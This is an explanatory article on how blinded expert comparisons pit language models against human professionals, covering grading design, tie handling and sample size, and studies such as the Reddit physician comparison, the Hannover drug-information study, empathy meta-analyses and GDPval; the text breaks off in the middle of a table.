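# Blinded expert comparisons of answers from language models and from people

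## How blinded graders compare people and language models

In a blinded expert comparison, experts in a field grade work by a language model and by people on the same task, without being told which is which. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The people's work serves as the human baseline, the standard for judging the model. These comparisons became pressing after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) counts at least 137 studies of chatbot health advice published in under a year.

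Researchers choose a set of questions or tasks and obtain an answer to each from a person and from a model. They delete phrases that give away the source and shuffle the order of the answers. Qualified graders then judge the answers, and the researchers count the votes or average the scores. Every step involves choices, and different choices can lead two careful studies of the same model to different results.

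### Questions and answers

*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for finding bias in medical studies of this kind, recommends taking questions straight from the setting where people would use the model. Questions that researchers write on patients' behalf may differ in wording and difficulty from those patients ask. Selection rules that favour short questions leave out complicated ones. Correcting a patient's spelling, or splitting a rambling message into separate questions, may help the model in a way that real use would not. If the model's training text already contained the question, a good answer may be memorised.

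Researchers either use human answers that already exist or recruit people to write new ones. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used replies that physicians had posted on a public forum. Existing answers show what people write under ordinary conditions, including when they are rushed, but the writers did not expect to be graded and may have been working to a different standard from the grader's. Recruiting writers solves part of this, because researchers can give everyone the same brief and control the writers' experience and time. But it also makes the situation artificial, and Ye and colleagues point out that people who write reference answers for a study may aim higher or lower than a physician would at work. A model's win over human answers is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote those answers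 and under what conditions.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's collection of work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals turned real pieces of their own work into tasks, each with a request and a finished product, which could be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a page of text.

The way researchers collect a model's answers can also skew the comparison. Earlier questions in a chat can influence later replies, so researchers usually open a new session for each question. The CHART Collaborative asks them to report the model's version, the dates of the queries and the prompts they used. Models also tend to give a somewhat different answer on each run, so a team that submits the best of five answers is measuring the model's best work rather than its typical work. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and gave each result to three graders,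 which makes nine comparisons per model per task.

### Hiding the source

If graders know where an answer came from, their opinions about AI can affect their ratings. Researchers should at least delete the model's remarks about being an AI and label the answers with neutral letters or numbers.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a much stricter protocol, though for a comparison of two AI systems. The psychiatrists who graded the transcripts knew only that the study compared two conversational systems. They did not know the hypothesis or that the transcripts came in pairs. The researchers replaced names with random codes and removed formatting markers, turn counts and information about response length. They also excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years.

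Blinding is limited because style is part of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone, so that graders would see what the model had produced. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name, so some experts may have identified the source from the text, which is called unblinding.

Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking graders where they think each answer came from. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of research ideas, reviewers marked each document as a real paper, AI-generated or unclear. Half of the 192 documents came from models and half from published research, so a reviewer could not score well by always giving the same label. Many studies do not report blinding their graders at all. Of the 24 studies reviewed in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated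 patient educational materials for diabetes*, six clearly reported full blinding, four reported partial blinding, and the other 14 either did not blind their graders or did not mention it.

Position can also sway a grader who sees two things side by side, and random order addresses this problem. In *Timeline-Bench* (2026), 43 professional video editors compared an AI agent's edit with a reference edit, shown as "Version A" and "Version B" in random order. They could not answer until both videos had played to the end at normal speed. Another remedy is to judge each pair twice and swap the positions the second time, as in *mimeo* (2026), a study of AI agents that draw on experts' public writing. That is awkward with human graders, who may remember their first verdict.

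### What the graders decide, and who they are

In a pairwise comparison, a grader sees two outputs for the same task and says which is better, or that they tie. Graders can instead rate each output separately, usually on a Likert scale, an ordered scale that here mostly runs from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales. It also repeats old complaints that people find rating scales unintuitive, that graders agree poorly when using them, and that most of the usual statistics do not suit them. An average, for example, treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though the two may not represent the same improvement.

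Pairwise comparison avoids the problem, since a grader only has to choose between two answers. But it doesn't measure absolute quality. A model can win with an excellent answer or with a bad one that is slightly better than the other. *CoArena* (2026), a system that ranks computer-using agents by people's votes, lets voters mark both results as unacceptable. It stores that verdict under its own label but counts it as a tie in the ranking, so readers can't tell from the ranking alone whether tied results were both good or both bad.

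Graders can give both scores and preferences. In *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, graders first scored each answer from 1 to 5 and could mark common failures. They then stated a preference on a scale from "much better" for one answer, through a tie, to "much better" for the other.

A single overall verdict also doesn't show why graders disagree. *JudgeProfile* (2026) explains this weakness by separating perception from prioritisation. Two graders may see different things in the answers, as when one spots an error that the other misses. Or they may see the same things and weigh them differently, so that one prefers the more detailed answer and the other the one that admits uncertainty. Separate scores can help to distinguish these cases.

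*A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and sorted what the graders had scored into 17 dimensions. Among these, accuracy means that the answer is factually correct, precise and free of errors. Completeness, or comprehensiveness, means that it covers every critical aspect of the question. Empathy means that it recognises and reflects the emotion or tone in what the person wrote. A grader asked only for an overall verdict may have to choose between a kind, thorough reply that contains a dangerous mistake and a correct one that is curt and leaves half the question unanswered. Each grader decides how to weigh these qualities, and the verdict doesn't show how.

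The qualities a study scores affect who should grade them. Ye and colleagues argue that patients lack the expertise to judge medical accuracy, while a physician's idea of an empathetic reply may differ from a patient's. One study may therefore need both. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, which dealt with questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated the answers for length, clarity, completeness and empathy. The best score for length was 3, because 1 meant far too short and 5 far too long. Anyone who averages the length scores with the others, assuming that higher is better, will get a meaningless result.

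Expert grading is also slow and expensive, which is a large part of why many expert comparisons are small. In *GDPval*, where the graders worked in the same occupation as the person who had done the task, each comparison took over an hour on average.

### Win rate and ties

The win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that the model wins, but its value depends on how ties are counted. Suppose that in 100 votes the model has 40 wins (*W*), 20 ties (*T*) and 40 losses (*L*). There are four common rules for turning these votes into a percentage. The last column applies the same rules to a second set of votes with more ties.

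| Treatment of ties | Formula | 40 wins, 20 ties, 40 losses | 30 wins, 50 ties, 20 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is a win for neither side | *W* / (*W* + *T* + *L*) | 40% | 30% |
| A tie is half a win for each side | (*W* + ½*T*) / (*W* + *T* + *L*) | 50% | 55% |
| Ties drop out of the count | *W* / (*W* + *L*) | 50% | 60% |
| A tie counts as a success | (*W* + *T*) / (*W* + *T* + *L*) | 60% | 80% |

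These studies handle ties in four ways. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) counts a tie as a win for neither side, although it compares numerical scores rather than graders' votes. *Command A* counts a tie as half a win for each side. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) leaves ties out of the calculation, and *Timeline-Bench* adds them to wins in a "win-or-tie rate". *GDPval* also adds ties to wins in its headline figures, but its appendix on time and cost savings counts only outright wins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the *GDPval* results, shows only wins by default and offers the figure that includes ties in a menu.

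How ties are counted also changes which score means the two sides are even. In the first set of votes, the model and the people each win 40% of the comparisons and tie in the other 20%, so both score 40% if only wins count and 60% if ties count too. A model with a win-or-tie rate of 50% is behind if there are any ties, because it loses half the comparisons and wins fewer than half.

People often pick a winner between similar answers even when they can choose a tie. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed votes from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed chatbots. Over 1,000 of the prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there". The replies to these often barely differed, but visitors still picked a winner 79% of the time. Some votes in any data of this kind are close to random.

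Small differences need a lot of votes. Lee gives a rule of thumb for the usual 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a difference that really exists:

*n* ≈ 2.63 / *δ*²

Here *n* is the number of votes, excluding ties, and *δ* is the distance between the win rate and 50%. If a model wins 70% of the time, *δ* is 0.20 and the study needs about 66 votes. At a 56% win rate, *δ* is 0.06 and the study needs about 731. The rule assumes independent votes, so three graders voting on one pair of answers generally contribute less information than three votes on three different pairs. A study with 100 votes may be too small to detect a real difference, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that the model and the people are equally good.

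### Preference, correctness and outcome

When a question has a single right answer, researchers can check responses against a key without a panel of experts. But most professional tasks, such as advising a worried patient or laying out a budget, have many acceptable answers. Automatic measures, such as counting the words a response shares with a reference answer, track quality poorly, so researchers rely instead on which responses experts prefer.

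Graders can prefer a wrong answer because it is clear and confident and they miss the error. In a pairwise comparison, the better of two wrong answers still wins. Jung and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and only weakly penalise factual mistakes. Asking for a separate accuracy score helps, but that score is still a grader's opinion unless the grader can check the answer against a firm reference, such as a clinical guideline or a diagnosis confirmed by later tests.

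Researchers have to follow what happens to patients to learn whether an answer led to a good outcome. Two studies from Kenya show the difference between grading answers and measuring outcomes. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, graders scored answers to written cases on 11 scales, including agreement with medical guidelines and likelihood of harm. The harm scores were predictions about hypothetical patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 clinics with 9,691 patients. Some clinical officers had help from a language model and others did not, and the main measure was whether treatment failed within 14 days. Experts had to decide what counted as a failure, based on what had happened to real patients.

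Another difference is that the trial tested clinicians who had a model's help, whereas the graders of the written cases compared the model's answers with the clinicians' own. A good answer may not help if the clinician ignores it or the patient cannot afford the drug. Good ratings are therefore a reason to run such a trial, but they cannot replace its result.

### Models that give feedback and models that grade

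In the studies described so far, the model answers the question or does the task, and people judge the result. The model can also have two other roles, and both change what a study measures.

Model feedback is a language model's comments or advice on a person's work, such as a student's essay or a designer's draft. The human baseline is a teacher's or colleague's comments on the same work. The person who did the work is often the natural grader because they know what they were trying to do, but they also have feelings about the criticism. Researchers can ask that person which comments were more useful or check whether the next draft improved, and the two measures may give different results.

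A model grader scores or ranks outputs in place of a human grader. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use, has a language model compare an AI system's work with an expert's on the same *GDPval* task, without labels, and pick the better. The system earns the task's full dollar value for a win or a tie and nothing for a loss. Patwardhan and colleagues trained their own model grader because it is faster and cheaper than experts, though they still recommend experts. The test of such a grader is how often its verdicts match those of human experts on the same pairs, which a win rate does not measure. Disagreements among the experts complicate this comparison.

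## ChatGPT against answers that clinicians had already written

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Ayers and colleagues published one of the earliest of these comparisons, and later teams have copied much of its design. They wanted to help doctors keep up with patients' electronic messages, which had become far more common during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could not use these messages because ChatGPT did not meet American privacy rules for health records, and removing identifying details might have changed the questions. Instead, they used questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where about 474,000 members could post medical questions for volunteers to answer. Moderators check the credentials of anyone who answers as a physician.

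### Volunteer physicians on Reddit

The team drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with one member's question and one physician's reply. In December they pasted each question into a new ChatGPT session, running GPT-3.5, and saved the answer. The physicians had written their replies before ChatGPT came out, so none of them could have used it.

Five licensed health professionals, in fields from paediatrics to oncology, graded the answers, and three of them judged each pair. They read the question and both answers, then picked the better one and could not choose a tie. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for its empathy, or bedside manner.

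Graders preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. Its average quality score was 4.13, compared with 3.26 for the physicians, and its average empathy score was 3.65, compared with 2.15. The graders rated 27.2% of the physicians' replies below "acceptable" for quality, compared with 2.6% of ChatGPT's. They rated 4.6% of the physicians' replies "empathetic" or better, compared with 45.1% of ChatGPT's.

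The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 75.0% to 81.8% for the win rate. That is about what 585 independent votes would produce, but there were only 195 pairs, each judged by three graders. If the three graders had always agreed, the interval would be about 73% to 84%, and ChatGPT would still be clearly ahead.

In the published examples, the graders did not always prefer the answer they had scored higher for quality. One person had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The physician listed eight warning signs and advised going to the emergency room if any of them appeared within 24 hours. The graders gave this reply the higher quality score, 4.67 against 4.33, yet all three preferred ChatGPT's longer answer, which scored twice as high for empathy. On a question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT had the higher average for both quality and empathy, but two of the three graders preferred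 the physician's answer.

Ratings of quality and empathy were more strongly correlated for the physicians' replies (0.59) than for ChatGPT's (0.32). Perhaps volunteer physicians who put more effort into a reply did better on both measures, but graders who liked a reply may also have rated it higher on both.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The graders were co-authors of the paper, which could have biased them even though they did not know the source of each answer. Nobody had tested beforehand whether the rating scales measured quality and empathy well. Graders could consider accuracy when they scored quality, but they did not score accuracy separately or count invented facts. The people who had asked the questions did not rate the answers.

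The setting also limits what the result means, because the volunteers were answering strangers without a medical record or an earlier consultation to draw on. Many messages that doctors get from their own patients are about other things, such as a prescription refill or a test result. The authors proposed that chatbots could draft replies for clinicians to edit, and called for randomised trials of this.

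### Reviewed answers from a drug information centre

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, also tested GPT-3.5 and used the same five quality labels, from "very poor" to "very good", but got the opposite result.

The questions came from the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School in Germany, which advises health professionals on medication. The team took 70 consecutive queries from June to October 2023. Physicians had sent 68 of them, and all but two were each about a specific patient. About half involved drugs whose effects might add up or work against each other.

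At the centre, physicians and pharmacists draft an answer, and a senior physician discusses it with them and approves it before it goes out. The authors estimate that this typically takes 30 to 120 minutes, although they did not measure it. ChatGPT took a few seconds. It received the original German text, including unexplained abbreviations, and no further instructions. Some queries did not contain a clear question.

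The three graders had one, four and 23 years of experience, the last as a specialist in clinical pharmacology. They preferred the physicians' answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases respectively. Each gave the physicians' answers a median quality score of 5 and ChatGPT's a median of 2, or "poor".

They also noted whether each answer contained anything factually wrong, which gives the separate check on accuracy that the Reddit study lacked.

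| Grader's experience | ChatGPT answers with an error | Physicians' answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 of 70 (46%) | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| 4 years | 23 of 70 (33%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| 23 years | 39 of 70 (56%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

The graders often disagreed about which answers were wrong, so no single row should be read as the true error rate. But all three found errors in at least three times as many of ChatGPT's answers as of the clinicians'.

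ChatGPT and the physicians also made different kinds of errors. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. It also recommended monitoring a newer class of blood thinners with a clotting test that does not work for them. The physicians' most serious errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that taking the blood-pressure drug ramipril with potassium can raise a patient's potassium too high. This part of the study was not blinded, because one colleague picked the worst errors from the physicians' answers and another picked them from ChatGPT's.

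Because of those errors, a physician who edits a chatbot's draft has to check it for mistakes as well as improve the wording. Krichevsky and colleagues suspect this could sometimes take longer than writing the answer from scratch.

The blinding failed almost completely. When asked which answers came from AI, the graders identified ChatGPT's in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. They were co-authors, like the graders in the Reddit study. They did not rate empathy, which probably matters less when one doctor asks another about a dose.

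### Patients as graders

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) tested answers to questions from the public, but in German and with the newer GPT-4. They took 100 questions from a website where medical specialists answer patients, 20 from each of five fields, including general surgery and paediatrics. They entered each question in a new ChatGPT session and asked it to write as if it were a physician.

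The graders were 64 patients from a hospital and nearby medical practices. They worked through the questions in sets of ten and produced 2,000 ratings each for ChatGPT and the clinicians. They rated ChatGPT higher for empathy (4.18 against 2.70) and usefulness (4.04 against 2.98). To rate usefulness, they had to imagine whether the answer would have helped them, since the questions were other people's.

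Fifteen physicians, three for each field, also rated ChatGPT higher on every measure, including correctness (4.51 against 3.55). This makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT did well in such studies only because nobody checked its facts, at least for GPT-4 and questions of this kind.

The physicians also flagged any answer they considered potentially harmful, which they did in about 5% of their judgements on ChatGPT's answers and 16.6% of those on the specialists' answers. Sixteen of ChatGPT's 100 answers were flagged by at least one physician, but only one was flagged by two, and none by all three. Most flags concerned too much or too little treatment or diagnosis, or poor explanation.

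The patients did not notice the problems in the flagged answers and gave them about the same scores for empathy and usefulness as the others. The physicians rated the flagged answers lower than the others, at 3.93 compared with 4.59 for usefulness and 3.84 compared with 4.62 for correctness. Armbruster and colleagues give the example of gallstones larger than 3 cm, which carry a higher risk of cancer. A patient who does not know this would not know that an answer should have mentioned it.

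### Why the results differ

ChatGPT beat the physicians on both public forums and lost badly in Hannover. The three settings differed in several ways at once.

| | r/AskDocs | Hannover drug information centre | German patient website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Members of the public | Almost only physicians | Members of the public |
| Language | English | German | German |
| Human answers | Volunteer physicians' replies | Team drafts that a senior physician approved | Specialists' replies |
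| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Graders | Health professionals | Physicians | Patients and physicians |
| Higher scores | ChatGPT | Physicians | ChatGPT |

The r/AskDocs and Hannover studies both used GPT-3.5, so the choice of model cannot explain the contrast between their results, apart from any updates between December 2022 and the following summer. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer than the physicians' in both studies, so greater length cannot explain the contrast by itself.

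The effort behind the human answers is an obvious possible explanation for the different results. When someone asked whether a splash of bleach could blind them, the volunteer on Reddit replied in three sentences, beginning with "Sounds like you will be fine". That may be a reasonable reply from an unpaid doctor with a minute to spare, but it is easy for a chatbot to improve on. The Hannover answers were written by people as part of their job, and a second person had checked them.

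A later study of the same forum had similar results. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 recent r/AskDocs questions with the most popular physician reply to each. Four medical practitioners rated these replies alongside answers from two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians' replies received at least 45% negative ratings on nine of ten criteria. Gemini's answers received more than 90% positive ratings on nine criteria, and GPT-5's did on seven.

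Cornelisse and colleagues warn against treating the forum replies as a benchmark of physicians' ability. Some of their criteria, such as good references and coverage of every part of a question, measure things that a volunteer on Reddit may not be trying to provide. The raters did not know which model had written an answer, but the paper does not state whether they knew which replies came from people.

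Physicians may also put more effort into harder questions. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated physicians' answers about weight-loss surgery 3.0 for empathy on easy questions and 3.3 on medium or hard ones. Completeness scores rose from 3.3 to 3.6. The model still scored higher at every level of difficulty, so any extra effort by the physicians closed only a small part of the gap.

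People who have time to research an answer can do at least as well as more recent models. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), trained researchers and three AI systems answered complex hospital questions in the same format. Physicians rated the human answers slightly higher for reliability and clarity, although the overall medians were equal.

Still, the effort put into the human answers cannot be the whole explanation for the gap between the Reddit and Hannover results. If only the human answers had improved, ChatGPT's scores should have stayed about the same, but they fell from an average of 4.13 to a median of 2. Part of that drop could be a contrast effect, since a mediocre answer looks worse beside an excellent one. But ChatGPT's description of Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller is wrong regardless of the answer it is compared with.

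Krichevsky and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT could handle lay questions but struggled with specialist ones. This is plausible, because a worried parent's question often has a standard answer that appears on thousands of web pages, while a question about a 79-year-old with failing kidneys who takes several drugs may not. A mistake about one of those drugs can also ruin the advice.

*ChatGPT versus physician-derived answers to drug-related questions*, a Danish study by Helgestad, Hjelholt and colleagues (2024), does not fit that explanation well. It also used clinicians' queries to a medication advice service. According to Krichevsky and colleagues, the evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answers as better than or equal to the physicians' in 39 of 49 cases, and GPT-4's in 48 of 49. But those evaluators were neither blinded nor independent, and the figures include ties. The study shows that specialist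 questions don't always lead to a verdict like Hannover's, but it is too weak to show that they make no difference.

Language may have mattered as well. Krichevsky and colleagues point out that about 93% of the training text for ChatGPT's underlying model was English, and they gave it German queries full of medical shorthand. They also cite an earlier German study in which Morath and colleagues translated 50 drug queries into English first. ChatGPT still answered 38% of them wrongly, which is within the range the Hannover graders found. The questions and graders were different, though, so translation might still have helped. ChatGPT did very well in German on the patient website, but that was with GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 may have handled German less well.

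The failed blinding is also a problem. If the graders distrusted AI, that could have strengthened their preference for physicians and led them to search ChatGPT's answers more suspiciously for errors, but it cannot have created the errors. Ayers and colleagues do not report asking their graders to guess the source of each answer, so we cannot tell whether blinding worked any better on the Reddit answers. If it failed there too, the graders' expectations may have favoured the chatbot.

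The two studies also defined quality differently, though they used the same labels. Krichevsky and colleagues told graders to consider the strength of the evidence, whether the answer was up to date and how well it fitted the patient. They also counted irrelevant or repetitive material as a fault. Ayers and colleagues used a single broad measure of information quality. A long, general answer could score well on that measure but badly under Krichevsky and colleagues' definition.

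On this evidence, the errors in the Hannover answers were a real weakness of GPT-3.5 rather than a result of biased grading, and the brief forum replies were easier for ChatGPT to beat. Human effort, type of question and language all differed between the two studies, so their effects cannot be separated. Researchers would need to change one at a time, for instance by asking the Hannover centre to answer the Reddit questions with its usual review. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5, so neither result is much of a guide to how a current model would do.

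### The pooled evidence on empathy

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one average. For theirs, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) found 15 studies, all from 2023 and 2024, that compared the empathy of chatbots and health professionals using questions from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the health professionals. In the other two, human dermatologists scored higher than the chatbots.

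The numbers that the team could pool also came from 13 studies, but this set is slightly different. It includes one of the dermatology studies and leaves out a cancer study that favoured AI.

The studies rated empathy on different scales, so the team converted each result to a standardized mean difference. This is the difference between the two average ratings divided by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are. In the Reddit study, the average empathy scores were 1.5 points apart and the standard deviation was about 0.79, which gives 1.91. That standard deviation was for scores averaged over three graders. Averaging reduces the differences between graders, so the standard deviation is smaller, and the result larger, than if the team had used individual ratings. The studies' results are therefore not fully comparable even after standardizing.

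The pooled difference was 0.87 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20. One way to make this number easier to grasp is to pick one AI answer and one human answer at random and ask how often the AI answer would have the higher score. Assume that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation *σ*. The AI average is then 0.87*σ* higher. The difference between two random scores has an average of 0.87*σ* and a standard deviation of √2 × *σ*, because the variances (the squared standard deviations) of independent scores add up. This gives:

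*P* = Φ(0.87 / √2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. So a randomly chosen AI answer would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. The same calculation for the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of roughly 65% to 80%.

This figure is not a win rate, because the calculation does not pair answers to the same question and ignores ties, which are common on a five-point scale. It is also based on an average of studies with very different results. The differences in individual studies ranged from −0.99, in the dermatology study, to 2.08, in a study of replies to patients' complaints, which convert in the same way to chances of about 24% and 93%.

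The statistic *I*², which estimates how much of the variation between results goes beyond chance, was 97%. The model version may explain some of this variation. The pooled difference was 1.03 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for GPT-3.5, but neither the GPT-3.5 figure nor the gap between the two versions was statistically significant.

The source of the human answers may matter more. The unweighted average of the differences listed by Howcroft and colleagues is about 1.3 for the five pooled studies with questions from public forums and 0.6 for the other eight. Professionals had replied to their own patients, with access to their records, in only two studies. One of these found a difference of 0.48, and the other was the dermatology study that favoured the physicians. These results fit the idea that chatbots compare best with quick replies to strangers, but two studies are limited evidence, and the studies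 also differed in other respects, including specialty and model.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and pooled the empathy ratings from four. The pooled difference was 1.02 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.60. *I*², which estimates how much of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was 73%.

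Three of the four studies are also in the larger pool, so this is not independent confirmation. The figure is also hard to reproduce. Howcroft and colleagues calculated differences of 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80 for the three shared studies, and the fourth found almost no difference between ChatGPT and specialists in bowel disease. The plain average of the four is about 0.6. The method that Richter and colleagues used tends to weight studies fairly evenly when results vary this much, so their calculation must have started from different numbers. They had to estimate missing measures of spread for some studies. The larger analysis is the better guide to the size of the effect.

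Both analyses pooled empathy scores, but people do not always prefer the more empathetic answer. In one study included in both analyses, on Chinese patients' questions about autism, GPT-4 scored higher than physicians for empathy. Yet Richter and colleagues report that evaluators preferred the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time, ChatGPT's 34.9% of the time, and a Chinese chatbot's in most of the remaining cases. Neither analysis could have included the Hannover study, where physicians won by the widest margin, because it did not measure empathy.

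Pooling more studies also cannot remove a bias that their designs share. Random errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out in a large enough pool, but a bias that pushes every result the same way remains in the average. The confidence interval still narrows as studies are added, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

The raters in all these studies saw only text, which is a weakness. A doctor in a consulting room can also show concern by nodding, leaning forward or waiting while someone finishes a difficult sentence, so the comparison leaves out much of human empathy. Even in a study of a hospital reception desk, where patients spoke to the system and heard its reply, the raters worked from a transcript.

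The raters in all 15 studies were also observers, judging replies to someone else's question, and 14 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy. More studies of this kind would give a more precise estimate of how observers rate written replies, but would not show whether patients feel better understood in a consultation. Howcroft and colleagues suggest testing voice chatbots in telephone appointments, which make up about a quarter of appointments with general practitioners.

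## Comparisons with work that professionals did for the study

When researchers commission the human work, they know who did it and under what conditions, and professionals who expect to be graded have a reason to take care. If graders still prefer the model's answers, low effort is less likely to explain the result than it was with answers from Reddit. But researchers can also set bad conditions, such as forbidding doctors to look anything up.

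### Ear, nose and throat cases

In one early comparison of this kind, as in the Hannover study, the clinicians clearly outperformed the model. *ChatGPT Versus Consultants* (Buhr, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used 41 case questions from ear, nose and throat textbooks and past German medical examinations. Each question matched a real case at the university hospital in Mainz. Three consultants with at least five years of training in the specialty and the free version of ChatGPT, as of March 2023, answered all 41.

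Each consultant then rated the other two consultants' answers and ChatGPT's, all unlabelled, from 1 (very poor) to 6 (excellent). The team chose a six-point scale so that nobody could give a neutral middle score. This produced 246 ratings of consultants' answers and 123 of ChatGPT's.

| Quality | Consultants, mean (median) | ChatGPT, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical adequacy | 5.3 (6) | 4.3 (4) |
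| Conciseness | 5.8 (6) | 3.9 (4) |
| Coherence | 5.6 (6) | 4.9 (5) |
| Comprehensibility | 5.8 (6) | 5.4 (6) |

The consultants scored higher on all four qualities. ChatGPT came closest on comprehensibility and did worst on conciseness, as expected with a median answer of 870 characters, compared with the consultants' 119. Longer answers had won on the public forums, but an expert can often answer an exam question by naming only the condition and the treatment. The shortest human answer was four characters long. Scoring conciseness separately also meant that ChatGPT lost points directly for its length.

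On medical adequacy, which matters more, the consultants gave ChatGPT one of the two lowest scores in 13 of 123 ratings (10.6%), but gave each other one of those scores in only 3 of 246 (1.2%). In one case ChatGPT attributed a patient's symptoms to an allergy when the cause was a potentially fatal skin abscess, which all three consultants recognised.

The design gave the consultants some advantages. They co-authored the paper, and the ear, nose and throat doctors on the author list all work in the same department, so they probably treat many conditions similarly. Each had also answered the question before grading the answers, and may have favoured those that agreed with their own. They knew that one answer in each set came from a machine, and they identified the source correctly 98.4% of the time. These advantages could have widened the gaps in the average scores, but they don't explain the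 missed abscess.

While the paper was under review, the team added answers from GPT-4. These were about 50% longer and scored slightly better for adequacy and coherence, but not significantly better for the other two qualities. Both versions are now long out of date.

### Office work from 44 occupations

The tasks in *GDPval* take an expert hours, compared with a few minutes for an exam question, and often produce a file that could go to a client. Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay if at least 60% of the work was digital. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and property brokers.

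The professionals who supplied the tasks had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. They produced 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each occupation. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and its author revised it in response. Experts then graded models' work on 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. OpenAI has made those 220 tasks public.

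A task takes about seven hours on average, according to the professionals' own estimates, which other experts checked. A summary table in the paper gives a higher average for the graded subset, 9.5 hours, because a few of its tasks are very long. Half the tasks in the subset take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

The human baseline is unusually strong. The professionals built the tasks from their own past work, so they could choose pieces they were proud of. They also wrote the requests and knew exactly what they wanted, while the model had only the text and the attached files. Low effort by the professionals is therefore unlikely to explain a model's win, and the comparison probably favours the human.

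#### The first scores

The team tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders judging its work to be as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. The paper also states that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure. The 47.6% figure is more reliable because it is for a named model.

Claude's score comes from 1,980 verdicts, nine on each of 220 tasks. As in the Reddit study, verdicts on the same task are not independent, so the 95% margin of error is between 2 percentage points (if they were independent) and nearly 7 (if all nine always agreed). The margin is much wider for a single occupation, which has only five tasks, so the paper's rankings of occupations are only a rough guide. In the government, retail and wholesale trade sectors, the strongest models came close to the experts.

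The paper also lists win rates for OpenAI's own models: 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. It defines a win as work that graders rated better than the expert's, but these figures may include ties. Claude had the highest score with ties included, at 47.6%, so if GPT-5 won 39.0% outright, ties added at most 8.6 points to its score. Perhaps graders rarely called a tie, or perhaps the 39.0% already includes ties. These four figures are safer to compare with each other than with Claude's.

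They show fast progress in any case. GPT-5 came out about 15 months after GPT-4o and had three times its win rate.

#### Why models lost

Graders had to explain their choices in writing, and the team grouped these explanations. Claude, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 lost most often because they didn't fully follow instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently left out promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, though GPT-5 and Grok did so least.

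A loss can mean that the model's work was dangerous or merely a little worse than the expert's. To find out which, the team gave a sample of GPT-5's losses to other experts:

| Verdict on GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Usable, but the expert's was better | about 48% |
| Not fit for use | about 26% |
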